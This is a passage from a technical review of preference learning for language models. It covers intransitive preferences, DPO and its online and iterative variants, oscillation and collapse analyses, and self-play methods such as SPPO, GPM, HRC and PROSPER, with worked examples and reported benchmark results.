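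Another approach is to have the judge compare responses on one criterion at a time. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that this reduces intransitivity but does not eliminate it. It describes two sources of cycles. A judge may be inconsistent on a single criterion, such as clarity, or it may be consistent on each criterion but produce a cycle when it combines them into one verdict. Separating the criteria removes only the second source, and that source can return if a developer later combines the separate verdicts by majority vote. *Back to Blackwell* credits Tversky's paper with the idea that combining criteria causes cycles.

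### Models' own preferences

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models repeatedly compare all pairs among 50 items in four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. A model's choices between jokes or moral options differ from its judgements of which response answers a prompt better.

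Chawla and colleagues tested strong stochastic transitivity, a much stricter condition than the absence of cycles. It requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C with at least the larger of those two probabilities. Preferences of 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 60% for A over C violate this condition, although the majority preference in each pair fits the ranking A, B, C. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) notes that Bradley-Terry preferences always satisfy this condition.

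For nearly every combination of model and task, the data violated this condition by more than sampling noise could explain. The result held when Chawla and colleagues kept the prompt wording and the order of the options the same. Some of the violations were cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and, by a strong preference, the old woman rather than the athlete.

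This is good evidence that one set of scores does not describe these models' choices exactly. It is weaker evidence of how inaccurate such scores are, because with enough repeated comparisons even a small violation becomes statistically significant.

Chawla and colleagues propose that each model draws on several rankings, each internally consistent, much as Regenwetter and colleagues proposed for people. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. But in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture put nearly all its weight on one ranking. The number of rankings has no obvious link to values. The mixture for Qwen 2.5 14B had the equivalent of about 4.5 rankings for isotopes, where there is a correct answer, and about 1.9 for jokes. So some of the inconsistency probably comes from gaps in knowledge.

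### What the probability theorems imply

Liu and colleagues used theory to calculate how often groups of people with consistent individual rankings would produce cycles. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, so a population can be described by the share of people who hold each ranking. When Liu and colleagues drew these shares at random, with every combination equally likely, about 6% of the combinations produced a cycle.

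Most of these cycles are very weak. For any cutoff s from 1/2 to 2/3, the share of mixtures in which all three majorities around the cycle exceed s works out to

$$2\,(2-3s)^5.$$

| All three majorities exceed | Share of mixtures |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6.25% |
| 52% | 3.3% |
| 55% | 1.1% |
| 60% | 0.06% |
| 66.7% | 0 |

In half of the cycles, the smallest majority is below 52.2%. The two-thirds cycle is the most extreme case that individuals with consistent preferences can produce. These results don't establish how common cycles are in practice, because real populations are not random mixtures. People who broadly agree would produce fewer cycles, and a population divided into three camps like those in the medical example could produce more.

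Liu and colleagues also proved that, for any fixed number of labellers from three upwards, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. The chance of avoiding every cycle shrinks exponentially. For example, if three labellers each rank n responses in a random order, any three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18. The responses can be divided into n/3 separate groups of three, which form cycles independently of one another. The chance that no group forms a cycle is therefore $(17/18)^{n/3}$, which is 56% for 30 responses and 0.3% for 300.

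But the average share of triples that form cycles is 1/18, or 5.6%, whether there are 3 responses or 300. The theorem describes the chance of at least one cycle among a rapidly growing number of triples (300 responses form nearly 4.5 million), so it does not imply that cycles are frequent.

The more general version of the theorem uses the Luce model, in which responses can differ in quality. Each response has a positive strength λ, and a labeller builds a ranking by choosing the best response with probability proportional to its strength, then the best of the rest in the same way, and so on. The probability that a labeller places A above B is

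$$\frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A+\lambda_B},$$

which is exactly the Bradley-Terry model. The population in the theorem therefore has preferences that scores represent perfectly. The cycles arise because Liu and colleagues take the majority of a small panel of labellers, and a small panel can disagree with the population. If the strengths differ and the number of responses is fixed, adding labellers makes the cycles disappear.

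Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will, with high probability, fail to represent human preferences accurately. Their theorem supports this if the goal is to reproduce the majority verdicts of a particular panel. Its assumptions rule out cycles in the wider population's preferences, so the cycles it describes are false ones created by thin data.

#### Whether a majority winner still exists

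A set of responses can also contain both a cycle and a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which the first three form a cycle but the fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote. If the dataset compared all pairs equally often, DPO would still give the fourth response the highest implicit score, because it also has the highest Borda score.

Conversely, if no pair of responses is tied and there is no Condorcet winner, there must be a cycle. Liu and colleagues proved that the probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls towards zero as the number of responses $n$ grows, even under the Luce model, provided no response can be more than a fixed number of times stronger than another. With three labellers, this probability falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves it. It falls because two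 of the three labellers might prefer any added response to the one that would otherwise have won.

A winner is still likely for the numbers of responses in typical preference datasets. If three labellers rank the responses at random, a winner exists 94% of the time with three responses and 89% of the time with four. Assuming random rankings is pessimistic, since labellers usually agree to some extent.

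Weak cycles can still affect what DPO learns when β is small. Suppose users prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 52% of the time, but the training data contains no comparisons of A with B. DPO then ranks B above A, as in the earlier example with a missing pair. At β = 0.1, training makes B about five times as probable relative to A as it was under the reference policy, although a majority prefers A. The net loss to users would be small, however, because 48% of them prefer B.

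## What happens when DPO is repeated on its own responses

Online DPO replaces the fixed dataset with fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses. This would help in the egg example, where training on a single pair moved the policy towards D, a response with three friendly phrases and no instructions. Two independent draws from the reference policy form a pair of A and D only 4% of the time. By θ = 1, D's probability has risen to 38%, and 31% of draws form this pair. Whenever a judge prefers A in one of these pairs, training on that preference lowers θ.

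### One round of online DPO

In the version described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the current policy generates several responses to each prompt and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring response becomes the winner and the lowest-scoring the loser. The policy trains on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss, and the next round samples from the updated policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simpler version that draws two responses per prompt and labels a whole batch before each update.

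The developer also has to decide whether to update the reference policy between rounds. Kim and colleagues keep the original reference throughout. In the iterative DPO that *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes, each round's policy becomes the reference for the next. The two choices can lead to very different policies after several rounds.

### How coverage improves

Kim and colleagues proved that online DPO can improve the data it trains on. If the first batch is large enough, the updated policy is closer to the best policy than the reference policy was, so its responses are more informative about the best policy. This makes the next update more accurate, and the improvement compounds.

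Suppose learning about the best policy takes C times as many comparisons from a badly placed policy's responses as from the best policy's own. Let ε be the allowed error in the policy's parameters and R the maximum distance between the best policy's parameters and the reference policy's. Ignoring constants and some logarithms, offline training can need $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, while online training needs the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$. With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give a million comparisons offline and about 39,000 online.

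The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, a log-linear policy and a judge whose labels follow the true preferences. Its offline figure is a worst case. The first batch still comes from the reference policy, so online DPO also needs the initial C comparisons. If the reference policy gives a good answer once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 1,000 pairs for that prompt has only an 18% chance of containing one.

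One remedy in the same paper is to draw half of each batch from a fixed distribution designed to cover all the features that the policy uses. In theory, two rounds are then enough, regardless of the reference policy's coverage.

### The supply of labels

Every round requires new labels. Three rounds with one pair for each of 40,000 prompts require 120,000 comparisons, which take 2,000 hours at one minute each. Pan and colleagues note that online methods need frequent access to a judge during training, which raises annotation costs. They describe a cheaper compromise, where developers generate one batch from the current policy before training and mix it with existing data.

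Using a reward model removes the delay, but human judgements are still scarce. Kim and colleagues point out that if the judge is inexact, the policy converges to the judge's preferences. The reward model was trained on a fixed set of comparisons, often between other models' responses, so online DPO improves the policy's coverage but not the reward model's. Most pairs of newly sampled responses also get only one label, because a policy rarely generates the same long response twice.

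### Offline and online runs compared

Several 2024 papers reported that online training beats offline training, and *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites three of them while arguing that offline methods still deserve study. Kim and colleagues repeated one of the tests with tighter controls. They trained a Pythia model with about a billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using a larger reward model as the judge. The online version ran for five rounds, and the offline version made five passes over the first round's data, so both started with identical pairs. Averaged over five runs, the online policy kept improving, while the offline policy stopped improving early and got worse after the first pass.

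They also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts at β = 0.05. The win rates below are from AlpacaEval 2, against GPT-4 Turbo's answers, and the last two columns are scores on question-answering tests:

| Training | Win rate, corrected for length | Raw win rate | ARC Challenge | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.4% | 62.5 | 52.5 |
| Offline, three passes | 41.3% | 41.2% | 65.6 | 57.2 |
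| Online, one round | 39.8% | 37.6% | 63.5 | 53.6 |
| Online, two rounds | 43.2% | 41.0% | 64.2 | 54.9 |
| Online, three rounds | 45.4% | 43.5% | 64.5 | 55.5 |

Online DPO scored 4.2 points higher than offline DPO on the corrected win rate, but offline DPO did better on both question-answering tests. Both methods used the same number of training passes, but online DPO also received newly labelled pairs in every round, and generating the responses for those pairs took extra computation.

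A label-matched test would give the offline policy as many new pairs as the online policy, all sampled from the starting model. Those pairs might add little, since quadrupling the pairs for the same conversations barely changed the score in the instruction-following experiment described earlier. So the online advantage probably doesn't come only from having more pairs, but this online-offline comparison can't separate the effect of quantity from that of online sampling.

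### Replacing the reference policy each round

When preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and each round reaches its optimum, replacing the reference policy has the same effect as lowering β. Each round multiplies the current probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so after K rounds

$$\pi_K(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{K r(y)/\beta}.$$

In the first section's two-response example, one round at β = 1 raised A's probability from 0.4 to 0.727. If the resulting model becomes the reference for a second round, A's probability rises to 0.914, the same as after a single round at β = 0.5. Ten such rounds match a single round at β = 0.1 and leave B with a probability close to zero. If the reference stays fixed, the second round gives 0.727 again.

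Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study what happens when each round only partly replaces the reference. They build each round's reference by mixing the log-probabilities of the current policy, with weight α, and of the original reference, with weight 1 − α, so the reference is fixed at α = 0 and fully replaced at α = 1. Under Bradley-Terry preferences, repeated DPO then converges to the policy that a single round would give with β(1 − α) in place of β, which is a tenfold reduction at α = 0.9.

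Their theorem on collapse covers a wider class of preferences, those with a strict form of the strong transitivity described in the previous section. If α = 1, repeated DPO moves all the probability onto the top-ranked response. If α is below 1, the policy always keeps some variety, but it can come arbitrarily close to a single response when β(1 − α) is small enough. They proved similar results for IPO.

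Putting all the probability on the best response maximises the average reward, but Kim and colleagues object that the policy then no longer reflects how strongly people prefer one response to another. They advise against replacing the reference in online DPO. Any error in the judge's ranking also does more harm as the policy concentrates on the response the judge ranks highest.

*TPMM-DPO* adds that replacing the reference carries label noise forward. Suppose wrong labels in the first round triple a bad response's probability relative to a good one. With a fixed reference, the second round estimates the margin from scratch and can discard that error, but if the reference is replaced, the second round starts from the tripled ratio and correct labels can only adjust it from there.

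The experimental evidence for this kind of decline comes from REBEL, a form of reward model distillation that uses the previous policy as its reference. In the chat experiment by Kim and colleagues, REBEL's corrected win rate peaked at 43.8% after three rounds and fell to 42.9% after five. A version that subtracted from the reward what the policy had already learned kept improving, reaching 44.1%. These differences are small, and REBEL's penalty setting changed over the first three rounds.

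### A three-response cycle over six rounds

If preferences form a cycle, repeated DPO can keep changing direction even with a fixed reference. The best-fitting scores depend on which responses are compared most often, and in online training the policy determines which responses those are.

Take the two-thirds cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, and β is 0.1. If the policy produced all three equally often, DPO would leave it unchanged. Suppose, however, that chance variation in an early batch has left A at 40% and the others at 30%. Solving for the DPO optimum in each round, with every pair drawn from the current policy, gives:

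| Round | A | B | C | Win rate against the previous policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% | 30% | |
| 1 | 29% | 15% | 56% | 51% |
| 2 | under 1% | 71% | 29% | 54% |
| 3 | 72% | 28% | under 1% | 56% |
| 4 | 23% | under 1% | 77% | 57% |
| 5 | under 1% | 89% | 11% | 58% |
| 6 | 99% | 1% | under 1% | 63% |

A starts out slightly too common, so C, which beats A, wins more than half its comparisons and gains probability. Once C is common, B gains because it beats C, and then A gains because it beats B. The swings grow until one response has nearly all the probability in each round, and that response changes from one round to the next.

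Every policy in the table wins exactly half its comparisons with the original reference policy, so six rounds of training have produced no improvement over it. A developer who compared each policy only with the previous one would still see steady progress, because each policy beats its predecessor.

At β = 0.5 the swings die out instead. From the same start, every response's probability is within 1.5 percentage points of one third after six rounds.

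### When repeated training settles

Chen, He and colleagues worked out when such swings grow. Let each majority in the cycle be 1/2 + a, and let λ be the share of responses sampled from the current policy, with the rest coming from a fixed source. They write β for the inverse of DPO's usual β. With the usual β, and with equal probabilities in both the reference policy and the fixed source, repeated DPO fails to settle at equal probabilities if

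$$\alpha^2+\frac{16}{3}\left(\frac{a\lambda}{\beta}\right)^2 \ge 1.$$

For the two-thirds cycle with a fixed reference and all responses from the current policy, the policy oscillates if β is below 0.385. At β = 0.1, it could still settle if no more than about a quarter of the responses came from the current policy. If the reference is fully replaced, no β is large enough to prevent the oscillation.

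IPO has the same condition with τ in place of β and 1/3 in place of 16/3, so its limit for τ is 0.096, a quarter of the limit for β. The original analysis focuses on IPO because IPO's optimum has an exact formula, and the DPO results are in the appendix.

Weak cycles are much less of a problem when the reference is fixed. At β = 0.1, even when all responses come from the current policy, the three majorities must reach 54.3% before the swings grow. By the formula in the previous section, only about 1.4% of random mixtures of consistent rankings contain a cycle in which all three majorities exceed 54.3%.

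Another theorem guarantees that IPO converges from any starting policy, for any preferences, if

$$\alpha+\frac{\lambda}{2\tau}\,\lVert P-\tfrac12\rVert < 1.$$

The last factor measures how far the preferences depart from 50% overall. For the two-thirds cycle with a fixed reference and λ = 1, a τ above 0.144 is enough. The corresponding guarantee for DPO is far too strict to guide practice. With half the responses from the current policy and a fixed reference, it requires β above 72 for this cycle, although swings near equal probabilities already shrink once β exceeds 0.19.

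### Simulations based on real ratings

To test the theory on more realistic preferences, Chen, He and colleagues used four responses to each of 7,497 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For every pair of responses, they picked one of the five criteria at random and turned the difference in ratings on that criterion into a preference probability. They then calculated 3,000 rounds of updates for each prompt, without training a language model.

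Choosing a new criterion for each pair makes cycles more likely. Even so, only 118 prompts (1.6%) had cyclic preferences. Another 4,924 had strongly transitive preferences, and the analysis left out the rest.

On the cyclic prompts, DPO's oscillations grew as β fell or as more responses came from the current policy. Replacing more of the reference made little difference on average, although it has a large effect in the theory and in the IPO simulations. On the strongly transitive prompts, a smaller β was the main cause of collapse, and replacing more of the reference had a weaker effect.

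In the simulations, sampling more from the current policy left the final policies slightly more varied, which contradicts the paper's warning that it pushes repeated training towards collapse. This is less surprising than it sounds, because under Bradley-Terry preferences the DPO optimum does not depend on how often each pair is compared.

The simulations were also run on sparse data, with each preference estimated from five simulated labels that stayed the same in every round. The general patterns held, but when updates were aggressive, DPO could follow very different paths on two sets of labels sampled from the same preferences.

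Oscillation should be rarer in real online training than in these simulations. Kim and colleagues ran three to five rounds, and a language model does not reach the exact optimum for each prompt in one round. Parameters shared across prompts may also average out some cycles. When a reward model supplies the labels, as in their experiments, cycles within a prompt cannot occur. Oscillation is mainly a concern when people or an LLM judge compare responses directly, while collapse can occur with any judge.

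## Whether methods built for cyclic preferences outperform DPO

When every response loses to some other response, DPO has no best response to find. Several methods therefore look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. These methods clearly improve the models they start from, but most of the improvement remains when researchers remove the part that handles cycles. Few of the experiments below include a comparison with plain DPO.

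### A policy that no other policy beats

The new goal is a von Neumann winner, the solution of

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that people prefer a response from π to one from π′. The best achievable value is one half, because the opponent can always copy the policy.

In the two-thirds cycle, the von Neumann winner answers A, B and C one third of the time each. Against an opponent that always answers A, its A responses win half the time, its B responses one third and its C responses two thirds, which averages to one half. DPO returns the reference policy on this cycle, so it produces this mixture only if the reference policy is already that mixture. If the reference policy answered A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, DPO would leave those shares unchanged, and a policy that always answers C would beat the DPO policy 62% of the time.

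With unequal majorities, each response's share is proportional to how far the preference between the other two is from 50%. In the earlier example, A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 60%. The distances are 40, 10 and 10 points, so C gets four shares and A and B get one each. The next table compares this mixture with the policy that DPO learns from all three pairs at β = 0.1, starting from a uniform reference policy:

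| | DPO | Von Neumann winner |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 98.5% | 16.7% |
| Probability of B | under 0.1% | 16.7% |
| Probability of C | 1.5% | 66.7% |
| Win rate against always answering A | 50% | 50% |
| Win rate against always answering B | 89% | 50% |
| Win rate against always answering C | 40% | 50% |
| Win rate against the reference policy | 60% | 50% |

The von Neumann winner protects against the worst opponent, but most evaluations don't measure this protection. Here it wins exactly half its comparisons with any mixture of the three responses, including DPO's policy. DPO looks better when the opponent is the starting model. A benchmark that measures win rates against one fixed opponent therefore doesn't test what these methods are designed to do.

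The two goals can also differ when there is a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues proved that, without ties, the von Neumann winner is a single response if and only if there is a Condorcet winner, in which case the two are the same. In the earlier vote on colours, the von Neumann winner is blue, while DPO would favour red. Without a Condorcet winner, the von Neumann winner is a mixture of responses, which Liu and colleagues present as a way to preserve minority preferences. But a Condorcet winner gets all the probability even if it beats each alternative with only 51% of the vote, unless a KL penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

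### One round of self-play

Self-play methods approach this goal by comparing the current policy's responses with each other. A widely used example is Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), by Wu and colleagues. As Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, restate it, one round works as follows:

1. Draw K responses to each prompt from the current policy $\pi_t$.
2. Use a preference model to estimate the probability that each response beats each of the K samples, and average these into a win rate $\hat P(y \succ \pi_t)$.
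3. Train the next policy to minimise the average of

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}-\eta\left(\hat P(y\succ\pi_t)-\tfrac12\right)\right)^2,$$

where η sets the size of the step.

4. Repeat with the new policy as both the starting point and the opponent.

A response gains probability if it wins more than half its comparisons and loses probability if it wins less than half. In the two-thirds cycle, suppose the policy answers A 40% of the time and B and C 30% each. The win rates of A, B and C are then 50%, 48.3% and 51.7%. With η = 1, an exact update changes their shares to 40.0%, 29.5% and 30.5%.

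This update is closely related to IPO. If IPO used the current policy as both its reference policy and its source of opponents, it would have the same optimal policy as SPPO, with η equal to 1/τ. SPPO is therefore more similar to DPO-style methods than its game-theoretic description suggests.

It also has the instability described in the previous section, which arises when the reference policy is replaced every round. When the policy is near the equal mixture in the two-thirds cycle, exact updates with η = 1 make it circle that mixture about once every 65 rounds, and the swings grow by about 0.5% per round. A smaller η slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

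The convergence proof applies to the average of all the policies from training. The average's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after T rounds, if η is chosen to suit T. To use that average, a developer would have to keep every policy and pick one at random for each answer. Experiments usually run for about three rounds and evaluate only the latest policy, so the proof offers little assurance about their results.

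The other self-play methods differ mainly in their opponents and updates. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), by Munos and colleagues, adds KL penalties that keep both players close to the reference policy. Its main algorithm trains the policy against a blend of the current and reference policies, and the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. SPO, by Swamy and colleagues, uses each response's win rate against other samples as the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning. INPO trains directly on labelled pairs, so it doesn't need to estimate a win rate for every response.

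### The General Preference Model

Self-play can only take cycles into account if its preference model can represent them. A network that reads two responses together can do so, but comparing K responses then takes a number of passes that grows with K². Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, proposed the General Preference Model (GPM), which reads each response once and turns it into a vector. With two-dimensional vectors, the log-odds that response i beats response j are

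$$s(i,j)=v_{i1}v_{j2}-v_{i2}v_{j1}.$$

The operation is skew-symmetric, so swapping the responses changes only the sign. The model therefore has no position bias and gives any response a 50% chance against itself. If every vector has the form (r, 1), the formula reduces to $r_i-r_j$, the difference used in the Bradley-Terry model.

For vectors of length 1, the formula gives the sine of the angle from i to j. Placing A, B and C at 0°, 120° and 240° gives log-odds of 0.866 for A over B, B over C and C over A. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 0.693, which reproduces the two-thirds cycle. For more complicated patterns, GPM uses longer vectors and sums the formula over successive pairs of coordinates. Zhang and colleagues proved that 2k coordinates are enough to represent any pattern of log-odds among k responses.

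#### Cycles built from separate ratings

The test of GPM on cycles used UltraFeedback's ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Each cycle consisted of three responses where, for example, A had a higher honesty rating than B, B a higher helpfulness rating than C, and C a higher honesty rating than A. There were four datasets of 216 to 363 instances, each leaving out one of the four criteria. A GPM based on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model correctly predicted 100% of the preferences in every dataset, while a Bradley-Terry reward model scored 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%.

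A ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so its highest possible score on such cycles is 66.7%. The Bradley-Terry model came close to this score on three of the four sets, though the paper describes the model as behaving like a random guess.

These results show that GPM can fit cycles, but they don't measure how often cycles occur. In the example above, the honesty ratings alone give the ranking C, A, B. The cycle appears only because the researchers switched to helpfulness to compare B with C. They also selected triples that formed cycles. Training ran for 50 passes, and the test used different pairs from the same dataset. A model that learned that every triple forms a cycle could have predicted many of the test pairs correctly.

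#### Ordinary preference data

On RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two responses, GPM raised the average score from 74.9% to 82.3% with Gemma 2B and from 90.6% to 91.9% with Llama 3.1 8B. A single pair cannot contain a cycle, so the gain must come from something else, such as a more flexible model fitting the training data better.

The advantage was also small or absent on RewardBench 2, a newer test in which the model chooses among four responses. Huang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on a similar dataset and found that, with Gemma 2B, the better of two GPMs scored 56.4% and Bradley-Terry 55.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B, both scored 70.1%.

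Zhang and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for three rounds with SPPO and with their own General Preference Optimization (GPO), which replaces the average win rate with the average log-odds. They ran each method with GPM scores and with Bradley-Terry scores. In all 12 comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, the models trained with GPM scores had higher raw win rates, but in 10 of the 12 their win rates were lower after correction for length. Their responses were up to 65% longer than those of the models trained with Bradley-Terry scores.

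The GPM paper suggests that GPM may reward thorough answers that cover several aspects of a question. But after one round of training with a length-adjusted version of GPO, the length-corrected win rates were 45.55% with GPM and 45.51% with Bradley-Terry. Length therefore seems to explain much of GPM's apparent advantage.

GPO's target mixture is also slightly different, because GPO balances log-odds instead of probabilities. In the cycle with unequal majorities, its equilibrium is 73% C, 13.5% A and 13.5% B. Always answering B would beat that mixture 52% of the time.

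### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Two-dimensional GPM vectors cannot represent both a cycle and a response that beats everything in it. One response beats another if the second lies less than 180° ahead of it around the circle. The responses in a cycle are spread all the way around the circle, so no response can have all of them less than 180° ahead of it. Huang and colleagues proved that vectors with more dimensions can represent both for some cycles, but that for any fixed number of dimensions there is a cycle for which they cannot.

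Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) adds an ordinary score to GPM:

$$s(i,j)=(r_i-r_j)+\text{cyclic part}(i,j).$$

In the unequal cycle, the log-odds are 2.197 for A over B and 0.405 for both B over C and C over A. Averaging each response's log-odds against all three responses, including itself, gives scores of 0.597 for A, 0 for C and −0.597 for B. Subtracting the differences between these scores from the log-odds leaves a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by 1.003 each. The scores alone rank the responses in the same order that DPO learns.

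On synthetic data with a three-response cycle and one response that beat all the others, HRC learned faster than a four-dimensional GPM and reached higher accuracy. Its advantage on ordinary data was smaller. On RewardBench 2, the best HRC scored 57.6% with Gemma and 71.0% with Llama, each about one point above the best alternative. The paper highlights HRC's 0.98-point lead, with both models, in the category for questions with several equally good answers. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of 102 questions, so that lead would amount to one question.

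In practice, HRC also separates the ranking from the cyclic part imperfectly. The theory requires the cyclic vectors to average to zero, but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may contain some of the ranking.

They trained policies with SPPO and with a variation called DSPPO, which changes the weights of the two parts over time:

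$$s_t=\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt t}\right)s_{\text{ranking}}+\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt t}\right)s_{\text{cyclic}}.$$

The main experiments set λ to 1. If the rounds are numbered from 1, the cyclic part is weighted 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, while the ranking's weight stays above 1.5. With the Gemma preference model, DSPPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2, 1.75 points higher than SPPO with both parts at full weight. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, it scored 46.8%, compared with 42.1% for GPM and 40.9% for Bradley-Terry, both trained with SPPO. So the best results came from a method that reduced the influence of cycles during training.

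### Several criteria at once

In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang and colleagues extend the game to judges that compare responses on several criteria. The opponent chooses both a policy and the criterion for the comparison. Ordinary self-play no longer works because the order of play matters.

Suppose response A always beats response B on accuracy, and B always beats A on brevity. A learner that commits to its policy first does best by giving each response half the probability. The opponent can then answer B and choose brevity as the criterion, which leaves the learner with a 25% win rate. If the opponent commits first, the learner can copy its policy and guarantee a 50% win rate on both criteria. Self-play relies on the learner's best guaranteed win rate being the same whichever side commits first, as it is with a single criterion.

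Their method, PROSPER, keeps the opponent close to the reference policy with a KL penalty. The best opponent on a given criterion then has an exact formula:

$$\pi'(y')\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{-P_\pi(y')/\beta},$$

where $P_\pi(y')$ is the probability that the current policy beats response y′ on that criterion, and β sets the strength of the opponent's penalty. Suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often, and the current policy beats one 80% of the time and the other 40%. At β = 0.2, the opponent gives the harder one a probability of 88%. There is no need to train a second language model.

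For each prompt, PROSPER samples responses from the current and reference policies and has a judge compare them on every item of a checklist written for that prompt. PROSPER then finds the item on which the current policy does worst against the strengthened opponent. It raises the probability of responses that do well on that item, using the same kind of regression as REBEL.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with Qwen3 14B as the judge. They compared PROSPER with RLCF, which scores each response separately on every checklist item and combines the scores with weights. They also tested a version that made one overall judgement per pair and a version that always used the reference policy as its opponent:

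| Method | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, corrected for style | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| RLCF | 42.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| PROSPER, one overall judgement | 44.2 | 42.0 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER, fixed opponent | 47.6 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 46.1 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

RLCF originally used DPO to train on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The RLCF results in the table use REBEL instead, to match PROSPER's training, but the released DPO-trained models performed about as well. Comparing PROSPER with RLCF is the closest the experiment comes to a comparison with DPO, and PROSPER performs much better.

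It is less clear why PROSPER beats RLCF. Both simplified versions, each missing one of PROSPER's two main ideas, also beat RLCF by a wide margin on AlpacaEval 2, so much of the gap probably comes from something all three versions share. The most obvious candidate is a judge that compares responses directly. Separate criteria helped on Arena-Hard but made almost no difference on AlpacaEval 2.

The judge used in training also preferred PROSPER's responses to RLCF's about two thirds of the time, but a policy should do well with the judge it was trained on. On five tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, PROSPER averaged 71.7, slightly below the starting model's 72.6. The version with a fixed opponent averaged 72.3.

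### How much of the gain comes from handling cycles

The most informative comparisons keep the online training and remove the cycle handling. For GPM and HRC, this means using Bradley-Terry scores, which cannot represent a cycle. For PROSPER, it means using the fixed opponent, which turns the game into ordinary maximisation of a win rate:

| Method and test | Starting model | Without cycle handling | Full method |
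|---|---|---|---|
| GPM with GPO, AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 23.1 | 42.2 | 37.7 |
| GPM with GPO, AlpacaEval 2, raw | 23.3 | 44.2 | 48.3 |
| HRC with DSPPO, AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 38.4 | 48.8 | 52.2 |
| PROSPER, AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 25.3 | 33.6 | 37.6 |
| PROSPER, Arena-Hard | 42.4 | 47.6 | 49.2 |

The GPM rows use the 2-billion-parameter preference models after three rounds, and the HRC row comes from training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The simpler version achieves between two thirds and five sixths of the full method's improvement in four of the five rows, and does better than the full method in the other.

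The rest of the improvement may not come from handling cycles either. In the HRC row, the simpler version uses SPPO, so the change to DSPPO also contributes. PROSPER's adaptive opponent gives the policy harder comparisons, which could help even if every preference fitted a ranking. Researchers could isolate the effect of cycles by testing whether these methods have a larger advantage on prompts with confirmed cycles than on prompts without them.

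All the versions in the table train on fresh responses from the current policy, an advantage that offline DPO lacks. They also use a separate preference model or judge. PROSPER's judge has twice as many parameters as the model it trains. In the maths experiment described earlier, a stronger judge alone produced large gains with ordinary DPO. A fair test would give DPO the same fresh responses and labels from the same judge.

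Zhang and Ranganath tested directly whether dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption improves training. They used PPO to increase the win rate of Pythia 2.8B against its starting model, with preferences estimated in three ways. The oracle is the judge that labelled the data and evaluated the results. The table gives the best win rate from 12 combinations of objective and penalty strength:

| Source of preference probabilities | Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data | OpenAssistant |
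|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| Model that reads both responses together | 69.9% | 65.1% |
| Oracle | 68.4% | 66.7% |

On the Anthropic data, the pairwise model predicted the oracle's labels more accurately than the reward model (85.2% vs. 81.4%), but the resulting policies were no better. Even perfect preference probabilities did not improve them. The experiment shows that a more expressive preference model need not produce a better policy, but it used a fixed opponent, so it doesn't test self-play.

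### The costs

Zhang and Ranganath attribute these results to difficult optimisation. On the Anthropic data, some settings produced a policy that won only 34% of comparisons with its starting model. Across all settings, the training loss predicted the final win rate better than the choice of objective, penalty or preference model did. They rank DPO as easier to optimise than RLHF.

Three rounds of self-play using GPO with the larger GPM lowered Llama 3 8B's MT-Bench score from 8.03 to 7.54, while the Bradley-Terry version raised it to 8.26.

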